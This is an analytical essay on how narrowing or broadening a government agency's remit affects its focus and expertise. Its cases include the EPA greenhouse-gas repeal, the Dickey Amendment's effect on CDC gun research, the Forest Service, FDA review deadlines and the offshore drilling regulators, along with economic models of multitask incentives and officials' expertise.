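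A weaker standard would have been easy to reverse. The EPA loosened its car standards in 2020 and tightened them again in 2021. A ruling that the agency has no authority would last much longer because of a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Before that decision, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a new administration could often adopt a different one. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. Kranz and colleagues argue that if judges accept the EPA's reading, a future administration could not regulate these emissions under section 202(a) until Congress changed the law. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) therefore presents the repeal as following the "best reading" of the act.

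### The litigation so far

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day the rule was published, and eighteen young people filed a separate case. In March, 24 states and some cities and counties joined the challenge, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). All of these cases went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

The litigation has moved slowly. In April the court set dates for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. They complained that the EPA had replaced its analysis of futility after the public comment period, so nobody could respond to the new version. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects that they want to delay a ruling until a new president can take office in 2029. Their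 complaint may still be sound, but delay would make strategic sense, because a new administration could abandon the EPA's reading before the Supreme Court had endorsed it.

On 17 September the EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants. In a further proposal, it argued that it lacks authority over greenhouse gases, Harvard EELP reports. Washington state and 24 other state and local governments challenged the power plant repeal in October. By 8 December 2026 the court had made no final decision on either repeal, according to *GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026).

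The repeal has made another case harder for the government. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damage under state law, and the Justice Department wants the Supreme Court to stop the suit. The department argued that such suits would let state courts "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator", while the EPA was denying that it had any such role. Michael Gerrard, a climate law scholar at Columbia University, said the department could still rely on the Constitution but that its argument was now weaker (Chemnick 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*). Industry largely did not ask for the repeal, and many companies that commented on the proposal warned that it could lead to more lawsuits and state rules.

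### One sentence about gun control

The EPA's opponents needed a long and very public process, but a much smaller change was enough to narrow American research on gun injuries. In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, funded studies of firearms as a cause of injury. One study, published in 1993, found that people with a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, accused the CDC of campaigning against guns and pressed Congress to close its injury centre.

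Congress kept the centre but added a rider to the 1997 spending law, under which none of the CDC's money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The rider is known as the Dickey Amendment, after Jay Dickey, the Arkansas congressman who wrote it. In the same law Congress set aside $2.6 million of the CDC's budget for research on traumatic brain injury, exactly the amount the agency had spent on firearm research the year before.

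The sentence does not prohibit research, but it also does not explain when a study begins to "promote" gun control. A hostile legislator could see a finding that guns in the home are dangerous as promotion. One more gun study would bring a CDC manager little reward, while one that angered Congress might lose the whole injury centre its budget. The matching $2.6 million made the threat believable. Arthur Kellermann, who led the 1993 study, and Frederick Rivara wrote twenty years later that no federal employee had been willing to risk a career, or the agency's funding, to find out what the rider allowed.

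The CDC largely abandoned the subject. According to Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, its spending on firearm injuries had fallen 96% by the early 2010s. Researchers left the field too. Garen Wintemute, an emergency doctor in California who put more than $1 million of his own money into his research, estimated that only about a dozen people in the country still specialised in it. In 2017, David Stark and Nigam Shah compared federal funding for the leading causes of death and found that gun violence had received 1.6% of the money expected from its death toll and produced about 4.5% of the expected publications. The rider cannot explain all of that gap, since $2.6 million was already very little for a cause of some 34,000 deaths a year. The fall in the CDC's own spending is better evidence of the rider's effect.

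The CDC's caution persisted despite later attempts to correct it. In 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama directed the agency to study gun violence and said that research was not advocacy. Congress did not provide the $10 million he requested, and little changed. By then Dickey regretted the effect of his amendment and had called for more research. In March 2018 Congress stated, in a report accompanying that year's spending law, that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence, but it left the rider in place and again added no money for this research.

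The CDC could have used some of its general injury budget for this work, but it did not return to the field on any scale until Congress explicitly funded the research in December 2019. Congress provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. The explicit funding gave managers political cover as well as money for studies. Reversing the rider's almost immediate effect had taken more than twenty years.

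### Does narrowing restore focus?

People who narrow a remit often say they are returning an agency to its core work, as American bank regulators did when they cut back supervision in 2025 and 2026. Critics reply that governments simply drop whatever causes them political trouble. If the aim is focus, the dropped task should be marginal or better done by another body, and the agency should use the time and money it saves to improve the rest of its work. If the aim is to avoid political trouble, the dropped task may be central to the agency's purpose, but it will have powerful opponents, and the remaining work need not improve. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing budgets, staffing, enforcement and results for the remaining tasks before and after the change, and by checking whether equally marginal tasks without powerful opponents survived.

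The 2014 ruling on permits did restore some focus, by relieving the EPA of small sites that the agency itself had tried to avoid. Scalia, who wrote the decision, said the EPA could still regulate the sources of 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from industrial and other fixed sites, compared with the 86% it had wanted.

The CDC case is a poor fit for the focus account. Congress moved the money to another serious kind of injury, but guns were among the leading causes of death from injury, and no other federal agency took over the research. The lost task was close to the injury centre's central purpose, and it was the one an organised lobby opposed.

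The EPA's repeal is recent, so most of the evidence on the agency's remaining work isn't available yet. The agency points out that its limits on traditional air pollutants from vehicles remain in force. Yet cars that burn more fuel also emit more soot, and the EPA left the resulting harm to health out of its cost estimates, although it had counted such effects in 2024. Eight days after announcing the repeal, it withdrew stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, according to AFP's *Trump administration repeals tougher rule on coal plant emissions* (2026). This withdrawal is weaker evidence of narrowing than it may seem, since the Biden administration's own review had found the older limits sufficient to protect health, and the administration had tightened them because better technology was available (Harvard EELP (2026)).

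Soot is a clearer test, because it is one of the EPA's oldest responsibilities. The administration asked the appeals court to strike down tighter national limits on soot, and the court refused in June 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reported. The EPA has also closed its research office, which also studied traditional pollutants. An agency that had dropped climate policy to concentrate on dirty air would probably have done neither. The critics' account needs adjusting too, because most of the businesses that bore the cost of climate regulation did not ask the EPA to give up its authority. The political pressure for the repeal therefore seems to have come mainly from the president and his allies.

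## Several goals in one agency: the theory and the evidence

Whether an agency gains focus by losing a task depends partly on how its tasks affect one another. In economists' simple model of these effects, an agency can neglect one of its goals even when nobody there is lazy and no lobby is pressing it to do so.

### How rewards divide effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An agent, who may be one employee or a whole agency, divides effort between two tasks. The principal rewards the agent at a rate *b₁* for each unit of effort on the first task, *t₁*, and at *b₂* for each unit on the second, *t₂*. Effort also has a cost to the agent, *C(t₁, t₂)*, such as time or fatigue. The agent chooses the two efforts that maximise

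*b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁, t₂)*.

Suppose an evaluator at a laboratory has to test AI models and also check that the tests are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A model might fail a hacking test because it cannot hack, or because somebody set up the test badly. The laboratory's director can easily count the models tested, so she gives a reward of 10 for each unit of testing and nothing for checking. Suppose too that the evaluator's cost depends only on total effort and equals *½(t₁ + t₂)²*, where *t₁* is the effort spent on testing and *t₂* the effort spent on checking. The evaluator does 10 units of testing, at which point one more unit would cost as much as it earns, and does no checking. The reward is 100 and the cost is 50, which leaves the evaluator with 50.

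The director now starts to reward checking too, at a rate of 8, but the evaluator still does only testing. With 5 units of each task, the evaluator would earn 50 + 40 = 90 at the same cost of 50, leaving 40 instead of 50. Each unit of effort moved from testing to checking reduces the evaluator's earnings by 2. The evaluator will do only testing whenever *b₁* is above *b₂*, however small the gap, and will be willing to divide the time as the director asks only if the two rates are equal.

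The director may not be able to raise the reward for checking to 10, because she cannot observe it well. If she tied a large reward to a poor measure, the evaluator's pay would depend heavily on luck, and most people want extra pay for taking that risk. She may do better to lower the reward for testing instead. Holmström and Milgrom used this argument to explain why so many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could measure part of the work. They assumed that people do some work willingly, so employees on a fixed salary would still make some effort.

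The all-or-nothing result comes from the assumption that only total effort matters. A more general cost is *½(t₁² + t₂²) + kt₁t₂*, where *k* measures how much work on one task adds to the cost of the other. With rewards of 10 for testing and 8 for checking, the evaluator's best choices are:

| How the tasks interact | *k* | Testing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete fully for effort | 1 | 10 | 0 |
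| They compete partly | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| They do not interact | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 18.7 | 17.3 |

If the tasks partly compete and the director raises the reward for testing from 10 to 13, testing rises from 8 to 12 and checking falls from 4 to 2. If the tasks do not affect each other, the same increase does not reduce checking. Economists call tasks that compete "substitutes" and tasks that help each other "complements". An agency with ten complementary tasks may therefore do better than one with two tasks that are substitutes.

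### From employees to agencies

Biber (2009) applied this reasoning to American agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. He expects an agency to do too little on any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. Congress rarely pays an agency by results, but it can raise or cut the budget, change the agency's jurisdiction or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. The president can block its rules or dismiss its political appointees. These rewards and penalties are much cruder than a bonus, and using them takes Congress's or the president's time and attention.

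Biber argues that the distortion arises even when an agency shares all of its principal's aims. Congress cannot be sure that the agency shares them, so it still has to reward what it can observe. This seems slightly too strong, because staff who care about a goal behave as though its reward were higher, and if they care enough they will not neglect it. But Biber is right that an agency can neglect a goal without being captured, so neglect alone is not good evidence that an industry controls the agency.

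An agency could try to solve the problem by finding better measures, but some goals are hard to measure. Rare animals hide, and people disagree about what makes a landscape a wilderness. Other measurements are possible but expensive. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in a single major bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Staff may also resist new measures that get in the way of the agency's mission, since agencies often pay less than private firms and attract people by offering a clear mission.

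Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole also argued, in a 1999 paper on the missions of government agencies, that having several tasks can weaken officials' career incentives to work hard. Officials seldom receive large bonuses, but good results can win them promotion or a better job elsewhere. This encourages effort only if other people can judge an official's ability from the results. When the head of an agency with one task does badly, observers have some reason to doubt that person's ability. If the head has six tasks and one goes badly, observers cannot easily tell whether the head is incompetent or was concentrating on the other five, so effort does less for the head's reputation.

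In the multitask model, effort moves from one task to another, whereas in the career model, adding tasks can reduce effort on all of them. Dewatripont and his colleagues therefore favour focused missions. Biber suggests that agencies with vague mandates often give themselves a focused mission, narrower than the mandate, by hiring from a single profession.

### Timber and owls

Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests. An 1897 law directed the government to manage them for water and timber. In 1960 Congress added recreation, grazing and wildlife as purposes, and in 1976 it told the service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals and to protect soil and scenery. Many of these goals are substitutes, since a hillside can't be both clear-cut and kept as wilderness.

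Timber is by far the easiest of them to measure. For many years the service's planning rules required a numerical limit on timber sales but set much vaguer standards for wildlife and wetlands. Managers judged field staff partly by whether they met their timber quotas. In the 1950s more than 90% of the service's professional employees were foresters, whose training centred on growing and harvesting trees. Some of the service's planning software in the 1970s and 1980s required a minimum amount of timber, whatever the effect on other resources.

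Logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s, well after Congress had widened the mandate. The service was also slow to find out what the logging did to wildlife. In the 1970s biologists began to worry about the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. The service lacked basic information about the owl, and officials cited the lack of data as a reason not to change their logging plans. In 1991 GAO found that the service and another land agency had usually failed to do the wildlife monitoring they had promised in their own plans. The model predicts this, because better information about owls could only make the timber quotas harder to meet.

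The service may, however, simply have been giving its most powerful principals what they wanted. Members of Congress from timber states were prominent on the subcommittees that set its budget, and they pressed for more logging, as did the Reagan administration. Part of the service's income also came from timber sales. Biber accepts that these pressures mattered, but points to surveys from the early 1980s in which the service's employees generally favoured timber production over environmental protection. It is hard to say how much of the neglect came from the difficulty of measuring wildlife.

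### Deadlines for drug reviews

The FDA has a similar conflict between speed and caution. It must keep unsafe or ineffective drugs off the market while giving patients prompt access to good ones. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, but a dangerous side effect may take years to appear.

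Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, studied the effect with two medical researchers, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) reported that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were also more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market. FDA officials disputed the data and the analysis, and Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in their figures, so the effect sizes in the original article are unsafe to rely on. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found both the bunching and a higher rate of later safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

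Reviewers' doubts about particular drugs do not seem to explain the whole pattern. If reviewers simply took longest over the drugs they doubted most, drugs approved after their deadlines should have had at least as many safety problems as the drugs they were compared with, but they had fewer. A more serious limit is that the comparison counts only safety problems. Patients also benefit when a good drug arrives sooner, so faster review may have been worth some extra risk.

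### Remedies and what they cost

Biber describes several ways a legislature can protect a neglected goal, the simplest of which is to take the decision back from the agency. The Forest Service used to designate its own wilderness areas, and it sometimes reopened them as their timber became more valuable. In the Wilderness Act of 1964, Congress reserved for itself the power to create or abolish such areas. This protected the areas from the service's timber quotas, but Congress has had to pass dozens of laws on individual areas since then. Legislators set up agencies largely because they lack the time for such work, so they can use this remedy for only a few decisions.

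Splitting the agency is the remedy economists and political scientists suggest most often. The Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided it in 1974. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development eventually went to the Department of Energy. Congress broke up the immigration service in 2002, and in 2010 it gave a new bureau the consumer protection powers that the Federal Reserve had neglected.

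Splitting tasks between agencies works best when the tasks have little to do with each other. Biber thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. The agencies would have to coordinate constantly, or another agency would have to settle their disputes and would face the original conflict between goals.

A legislature can also try to change an agency's culture. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. To do this work, many agencies hired biologists and other specialists, who brought different professional values. Several scholars credit the law with changing the Army Corps of Engineers, a dam-building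 agency that had been notably hostile to environmental concerns.

Other agencies kept the new specialists away from important decisions or paid consultants to write the statements. Managers had often settled on a project before the study began. Biber finds the overall evidence ambiguous, partly because nobody can observe the same agencies without the law. The law seems to have worked best where agencies faced outside pressure, especially lawsuits. A change of culture can also make staff so committed to the new goal that they neglect the old one.

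Another option is to give a second agency, with a different mission, a formal right to comment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, used to prioritise approving them quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take the advice of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. They did not measure the separate effect of lawsuits, which may explain part of the change. Commenting takes little effort, but the deciding agency can ignore the comments. Officials may also decide that criticising another agency in public is not worth the political trouble.

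An agency has more influence over another if it can veto its decisions. Since the early 1980s the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, has reviewed major regulations to check that their benefits justify their costs. Almost 90% of the EPA rules it reviewed between 1998 and 2000 changed as a result. OMB has this influence because the president supports it. Agencies without such support have found it much harder to control one another. The EPA, for example, struggled to make the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, obey the clean air laws.

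The Endangered Species Act relies on private lawsuits instead. When a federal project might harm a listed species, the Fish and Wildlife Service gives an opinion on whether the project would threaten the species' survival. The agency behind the project can technically ignore this opinion, but anyone may then sue, and a court will probably stop the work. In 1978 the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam, which had cost more than $110 million, to protect a small fish. Congress later exempted the dam. Lawsuits over the spotted owl likewise led the Forest Service to cut logging sharply and spend more on wildlife research, which the laws of 1960 and 1976 had not made it do.

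These cases were rare. In a 1992 study of more than 73,000 consultations under the act over about five years, only about 130 ended in a finding that a project threatened a species, and only 18 projects were stopped. The numbers may be low because the Fish and Wildlife Service was timid, or because other agencies changed their plans early to avoid a bad opinion. Vetoes can also cause long delays. At the Port of Oakland in California, several agencies with narrow goals and the power to block a dredging project spent years in reviews and litigation without resolving whether it could go ahead.

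The remedies that force an agency to change thus tend to cause the most delay and litigation, while those that cause less depend on the agency's willingness to listen. A legislature that cares only mildly about a neglected goal may reasonably leave things as they are.

### Do agencies with several goals perform worse?

Case studies like these help show how neglect happens, but scholars tend to choose agencies known for their problems. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, compared 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, OMB staff in the George W. Bush administration had worked with agencies to grade nearly every federal programme. Carrigan used the part of each grade that measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether a programme had achieved its goals. He averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

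The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average. The 95 agencies with no regulatory programmes scored 56.2, and the 11 that only regulated scored 63.3. The combined agencies were therefore about 9 points below the average for all the others. The gap was 9.5 points (standard error 3.6) when Carrigan controlled for funding and for whether experts considered an agency liberal or conservative, and also 9.5 points (standard error 4.1) when he compared agencies within the same government department. Gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, and 9.5 points is about a fifth of the combined agencies' average score.

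The details fit the multitask model less well. These agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, whereas the regulatory programmes should have scored lower if the agencies had sacrificed regulation to their other goals. Weak performance on both is closer to what Dewatripont and his colleagues would expect, since in their model extra tasks reduce effort on everything. Averages can hide opposite patterns in individual agencies, though, so some of the 38 may still have neglected regulation.

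Carrigan also tested whether confusion about goals explained the gap. In surveys of federal employees in 2006 and 2008, about 29% of staff at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Accounting for this reduced the gap by about a seventh, from 9.5 points to 8.2, and made almost no difference when he compared agencies within departments. The survey question is a rough measure, but most of the gap seems to have some other cause.

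Having several kinds of programme was not always a disadvantage. Agencies that mixed research programmes with other work did about as well as those that did not, and the same was true of several types of grants and loans. The main exception was that agencies scored about 11 points lower when they combined services provided directly by federal employees with other programmes.

Combining goals may do more harm when an agency has to support and restrain the same people or firms. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to be in this position. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helped to explain the poor results. The imaginary Battery Fire Office would face the same conflict if it had to promote battery exports.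 These findings are mainly evidence of the risk in giving an agency a wide range of goals, and are weaker evidence about giving it a wide range of subjects.

The scores are open to question because they measured whether a programme met its stated goals, and those goals could be bad ones. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's 2017 book on the subject noted the possible objection that a regulator could score well while efficiently destroying an industry or protecting established firms from competition. The scores also tended to favour conservative agencies. A political gap as wide as that between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior meant a difference of roughly 11 points, more than the penalty for combining tasks. Carrigan's controls should remove much of this bias but may not remove it all.

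A harder problem is that agencies with several goals may have been given more difficult jobs. Suppose one office tests phone batteries in a laboratory, while another regulates scooters, subsidises repair shops and investigates fires in rented flats where nobody keeps records. The second office will probably miss more of its targets. If a minister split it into three, all three might still miss their targets because the work would be just as hard. Events outside an agency's control can also make it look like a poor performer, as *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (2025) points out.

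This worry has a practical basis, because governments have a good reason to put entangled tasks together. In Carrigan's own formal model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), one agency with competing missions can do better than two separate agencies if the work needs close coordination. Such tasks are likely to be hard under any arrangement. Comparing agencies within a department removes only part of the difference in difficulty, because agencies in the same department can do very different work. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, contains both the Forest Service and the office that runs food stamps.

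There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. If governments break up the combined agencies that do worst, the ones that remain will be those that coped best, and a comparison will understate the harm of combining goals. Carrigan's figures are good evidence that combined agencies met fewer of their goals in those years, but much weaker evidence that splitting an agency would raise its score by 9.5 points. Following a single agency through a split would be a better test of that.

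### The Minerals Management Service

The most famous recent split was that of the Minerals Management Service, after an oil spill. From 1982 the agency, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

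Investigators and politicians soon blamed the agency's design. According to *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*, federal investigations found that the regulator had become too close to the oil industry, and that its structure favoured energy development over safety and the environment. This explanation fits the multitask model, because officials could count leases, barrels and dollars every month, while good safety work showed up mostly as an absence of accidents.

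About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency because its three missions conflicted. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over collecting money in October 2010. A year later the department divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

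Carrigan disputes much of the standard account. He examined the agency's history, its budgets and hearings where its officials testified, and found little sign that collecting revenue had weakened safety regulation. The revenue and safety staff were already far apart within the organisation. The department had designed the agency that way in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, which previously did both jobs, had neglected one of them.

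Leasing and safety were much more closely connected, and Carrigan accepts that this allowed officials to put development first. But the department had joined them because the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management, which shared responsibility for offshore energy before 1982, had coordinated badly. Decisions about where to drill, how to drill and what the environment can bear depend on much of the same information. Carrigan attributes the agency's emphasis on production mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil.

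If he is right, a separate safety bureau before 2010 would have faced the same presidents and Congress, who could have underfunded it or appointed a compliant director. But his argument does not show that structure was irrelevant. A safety manager inside a combined agency may lose an argument over a lease or a drilling plan in private. The head of a separate bureau can object openly, which at least makes it easier for outsiders to see that somebody has overruled the safety staff.

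The department has now reversed part of the split. On 3 April 2026 it announced that it would reunite the leasing and safety bureaus, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July, creating the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). The merger does not include the revenue office.

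The reasons for the merger resemble those for the 1982 design. The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* lists better coordination and less duplication among the merger's aims. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe said that people had discussed reuniting the bureaus ever since the split, and that the oil industry had not pushed for the decision. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* reported that officials promised to keep the bureaus' legal powers and the existing protections the same. But two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep.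 Jared Huffman's office.

By Carrigan's account, the separation of leasing from safety mattered most, and the department has now undone it. The department has kept revenue separate, which mattered least because revenue and safety had little to do with each other even before 2010. Leasing and safety have the most to gain from coordination but also conflict the most, so the merger could both speed up sensible decisions and make it easier to overrule inspectors. The merged agency is less than five months old and major spills are rare, so it is too soon to judge it by accidents. Inspections, fines and the number of experienced safety staff should give an earlier indication, although the Trump administration's support for more offshore drilling will make it hard to separate the effects of the merger from those of the policy.

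## Mandate breadth and technical expertise

The number of experienced safety staff at the merged offshore agency will measure only part of its expertise. An agency's expertise consists of people, methods, data and access. The people have skills and judgement, much of which they have never written down. The methods include test procedures, statistical models and software, and the data include past results and firms' confidential records. Access means being able to get new evidence, such as internal documents or a product that is not yet on sale.

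### What survives a reorganisation

Suppose a minister moves the imaginary Battery Fire Office into a transport ministry in another city. Its files and written test procedures can move within weeks, and its legal right to enter factories can move if parliament transfers the power. Access that companies gave voluntarily is less secure, because it may have depended on their trust in particular officials. Staff are the hardest to move. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the affected employees left. GAO reported in 2022 that both agencies had largely recovered in size, but that most of their staff were new and less experienced.

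The parts also depend on one another. A new employee can follow a written test procedure but may not recognise a suspicious result, and old data are much less useful when nobody remembers how the agency collected them.

### Why officials bother to learn

An agency cannot hire all the expertise it needs. An official may need years to learn which of the agency's old records are reliable or how its rules work in practice, and much of this knowledge is of little use in another job. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why anyone would make the effort to learn it when the private sector often pays more.

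Their model has a legislature and an official, and lasts two periods. In each period the official chooses a policy *x*, and the outcome is *y = x + ω*, where *ω* stands for circumstances that only an expert can observe before choosing. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, while the official prefers a higher one. The legislature restricts the official to policies between *−D* and *D*, so *D* measures the official's discretion. The official can become an expert at a cost *c*.

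Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy and may gain expertise and stay in order to influence the outcome. The "slackers" care only about pay, and they leave without gaining any expertise because an outside job pays more in the second period. The legislature has a reason to give experts more discretion, because they can correct for circumstances that would otherwise push the outcome far from 0. But it has to accept that they will also push the outcome towards their own preference.

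In simplified form, a zealot will invest in expertise if

*v₁ + p(v₂ − g) > c*,

where *v₁* and *v₂* are the values to the official of using the knowledge in each period, *p* is the chance of keeping the job, and *g* is the pay given up by staying. Suppose that learning costs 10, using the knowledge is worth 6 in each period, and staying costs 1 in lost pay. Learning is then worthwhile only if the official has more than an 80% chance of keeping the job. If the legislature gives experts more discretion in the second period, so that *v₂* rises to 8, a chance of about 57% is enough. Job security and discretion therefore reinforce each other.

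In the full model, officials don't invest in expertise if their jobs are too insecure, acquiring it takes too much effort or government pay is too low. Nor do they invest if they disagree too strongly with legislators, because the legislature then gives them no discretion. Expertise also disappears when almost every official is a zealot, since each can take a better-paid job and rely on an equally committed successor to do the work. Only officials with strong views about policy invest, so a legislature that wants expertise has to tolerate some disagreement.

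This reasoning applies only to knowledge that is at least partly specific to the job. A chemist may learn a new technique simply because companies will pay for it. In a related model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that the best pay and promotion policies are quite different when staff expertise has value in the private sector.

### Focus or influence?

Gailmard and Patty's argument has implications for changes of remit, although they do not model them. If a government drops a subject, officials who specialise in it may keep their salaries but can no longer use their knowledge, so *v₂* falls to zero. If they only fear that the government will drop the subject, the expected return on expertise still falls, and they have less reason to learn. An unpredictable remit can therefore weaken expertise even in subjects that the agency never loses.

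A simpler view is that people who work on fewer subjects develop deeper expertise because they get more practice at each. That is plausible, but its predictions can differ from those of Gailmard and Patty's argument. Suppose one office covers ten hazards under a stable statute, while another covers a single hazard that ministers redefine every year. The simpler view predicts deeper expertise in the second office, whereas Gailmard and Patty's argument predicts it in the first.

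The two views differ less about a single cut that everyone believes is final. Specialists in the dropped subject will probably leave, but the remaining staff may invest more if the cut makes their own work more secure. One test of the incentive argument would be whether resignations rise and training falls after a government threatens a cut but before it makes one. The CDC's retreat from gun research fits this argument, since researchers left a field that the law had not closed, but it is an imperfect test because the CDC had also stopped funding them.

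### The FDA in 2007

The FDA regulates products from cosmetics to heart valves, so the focus view would predict shallow expertise. In December 2006 Commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach asked the FDA's Science Board, which advises the commissioner, whether the agency's science could support its work. The board's report, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), written by a panel of three board members and 30 outside advisers, concluded that the FDA could no longer fulfil its mission without a large and lasting increase in funding.

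The panel split into groups to examine six FDA centres and three subjects that concerned all of them: genomics, information technology and safety surveillance. Its members interviewed staff and outside stakeholders, read earlier reviews and asked the agency to list its own scientific gaps. They did not evaluate individual laboratories or scientists. The historical figures are also rough. Peter Barton Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel who wrote an appendix to the FDA Science Board report, found that the agency had no consistent record of its past budgets, staffing and workload, so he filled the gaps by extrapolating.

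Many of the advisers had worked for companies that the FDA regulates. Gail Cassell, who chaired the panel, was a vice president of the drug maker Eli Lilly, and the head of the food group worked for Mars. These advisers could judge the science well, but their industries also stood to gain from a better-staffed FDA that could review products faster. The commissioner had not asked the panel to assess the agency's resources, but the panel did so because its members thought the scientific gaps were inseparable from two decades of inadequate funding.

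By the panel's count, Congress passed about 125 statutes between 1988 and 2007 that directly affected the FDA's responsibilities, and none came with the extra staff and money needed to carry it out. Over the same period, the number of employees Congress funded rose by 646, or 9%, while inflation cost the agency more than $300 million. The number of statutes is a crude measure of workload, because a minor amendment counts as much as a new regulatory programme. But many of these laws required new regulations, and almost all required some scientific knowledge.

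The panel was most worried about food. Funding cuts had led the FDA to reduce food inspections by 78% over 35 years, and the agency estimated that it inspected each food manufacturer at most once a decade. It had no staff inspecting farms or shops. The FDA had 14 staff and a budget of $3.5 million for cosmetics, an industry with more than $60 billion in annual sales. Manufacturers were starting to use nanotechnology in cosmetics, but very few people in the FDA understood it.

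The FDA was also falling behind in new areas of medical science. Drug companies had moved towards methods based on genes and molecules, while the FDA's ways of evaluating drugs had changed little in half a century. For example, one company developed a genetic test that could identify, with more than 97% accuracy, which patients were at risk of a severe allergic reaction to an HIV drug. Companies sent the FDA a growing amount of genetic data, but the agency could not review it properly without improvised help from outside scientists. The panel listed seven other fields that strained the agency, including medical imaging, robotics and tissue-based products.

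The FDA still had access to companies' evidence, but every other part of its expertise was in trouble. Its staff turnover in key scientific fields was twice that of other government agencies. It could legally require companies to submit clinical trial results, but it no longer had the capacity to use this evidence. It kept many of the results on paper in warehouses, with no backup and no efficient way to search them.

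### Breadth or underfunding?

A comparison within the FDA provides the best evidence that money was the main problem. The panel found serious weaknesses across the agency, "with the possible exception" of some drug and device reviews that industry fees supported. The whole agency had the same broad remit, but the parts with growing income performed best. Applied Clinical Trials' *Limited Resources Undermine FDA* reported that by 2008 fees supplied almost a quarter of the FDA's budget and almost half of its drug centre's. BioEd Online's *Regulator under siege* reported that other functions had suffered since the fees began.

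Breadth may still help explain which parts of the agency suffered most. In 1991, before the fees existed, an earlier advisory committee complained that the food programme was losing resources and that FDA managers showed little interest in it. The leaders of a separate food agency could not have neglected food in favour of drugs, although Congress could still have underfunded it. New duties also took staff from old ones. Hutt wrote that to carry out a new statute, the FDA had to "abandon work on an old one".

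Some of the differences came from management. The centre for biologics, which regulates vaccines and blood products, set research priorities carefully, used outside reviewers and involved its laboratory scientists in product reviews. Other centres did these things less consistently. Underfunding best explains the FDA's general decline, while its broad mandate gave managers more opportunity to let some subjects decline faster than others. The two causes are hard to separate completely because each unfunded statute both widened the agency's duties and stretched its budget.

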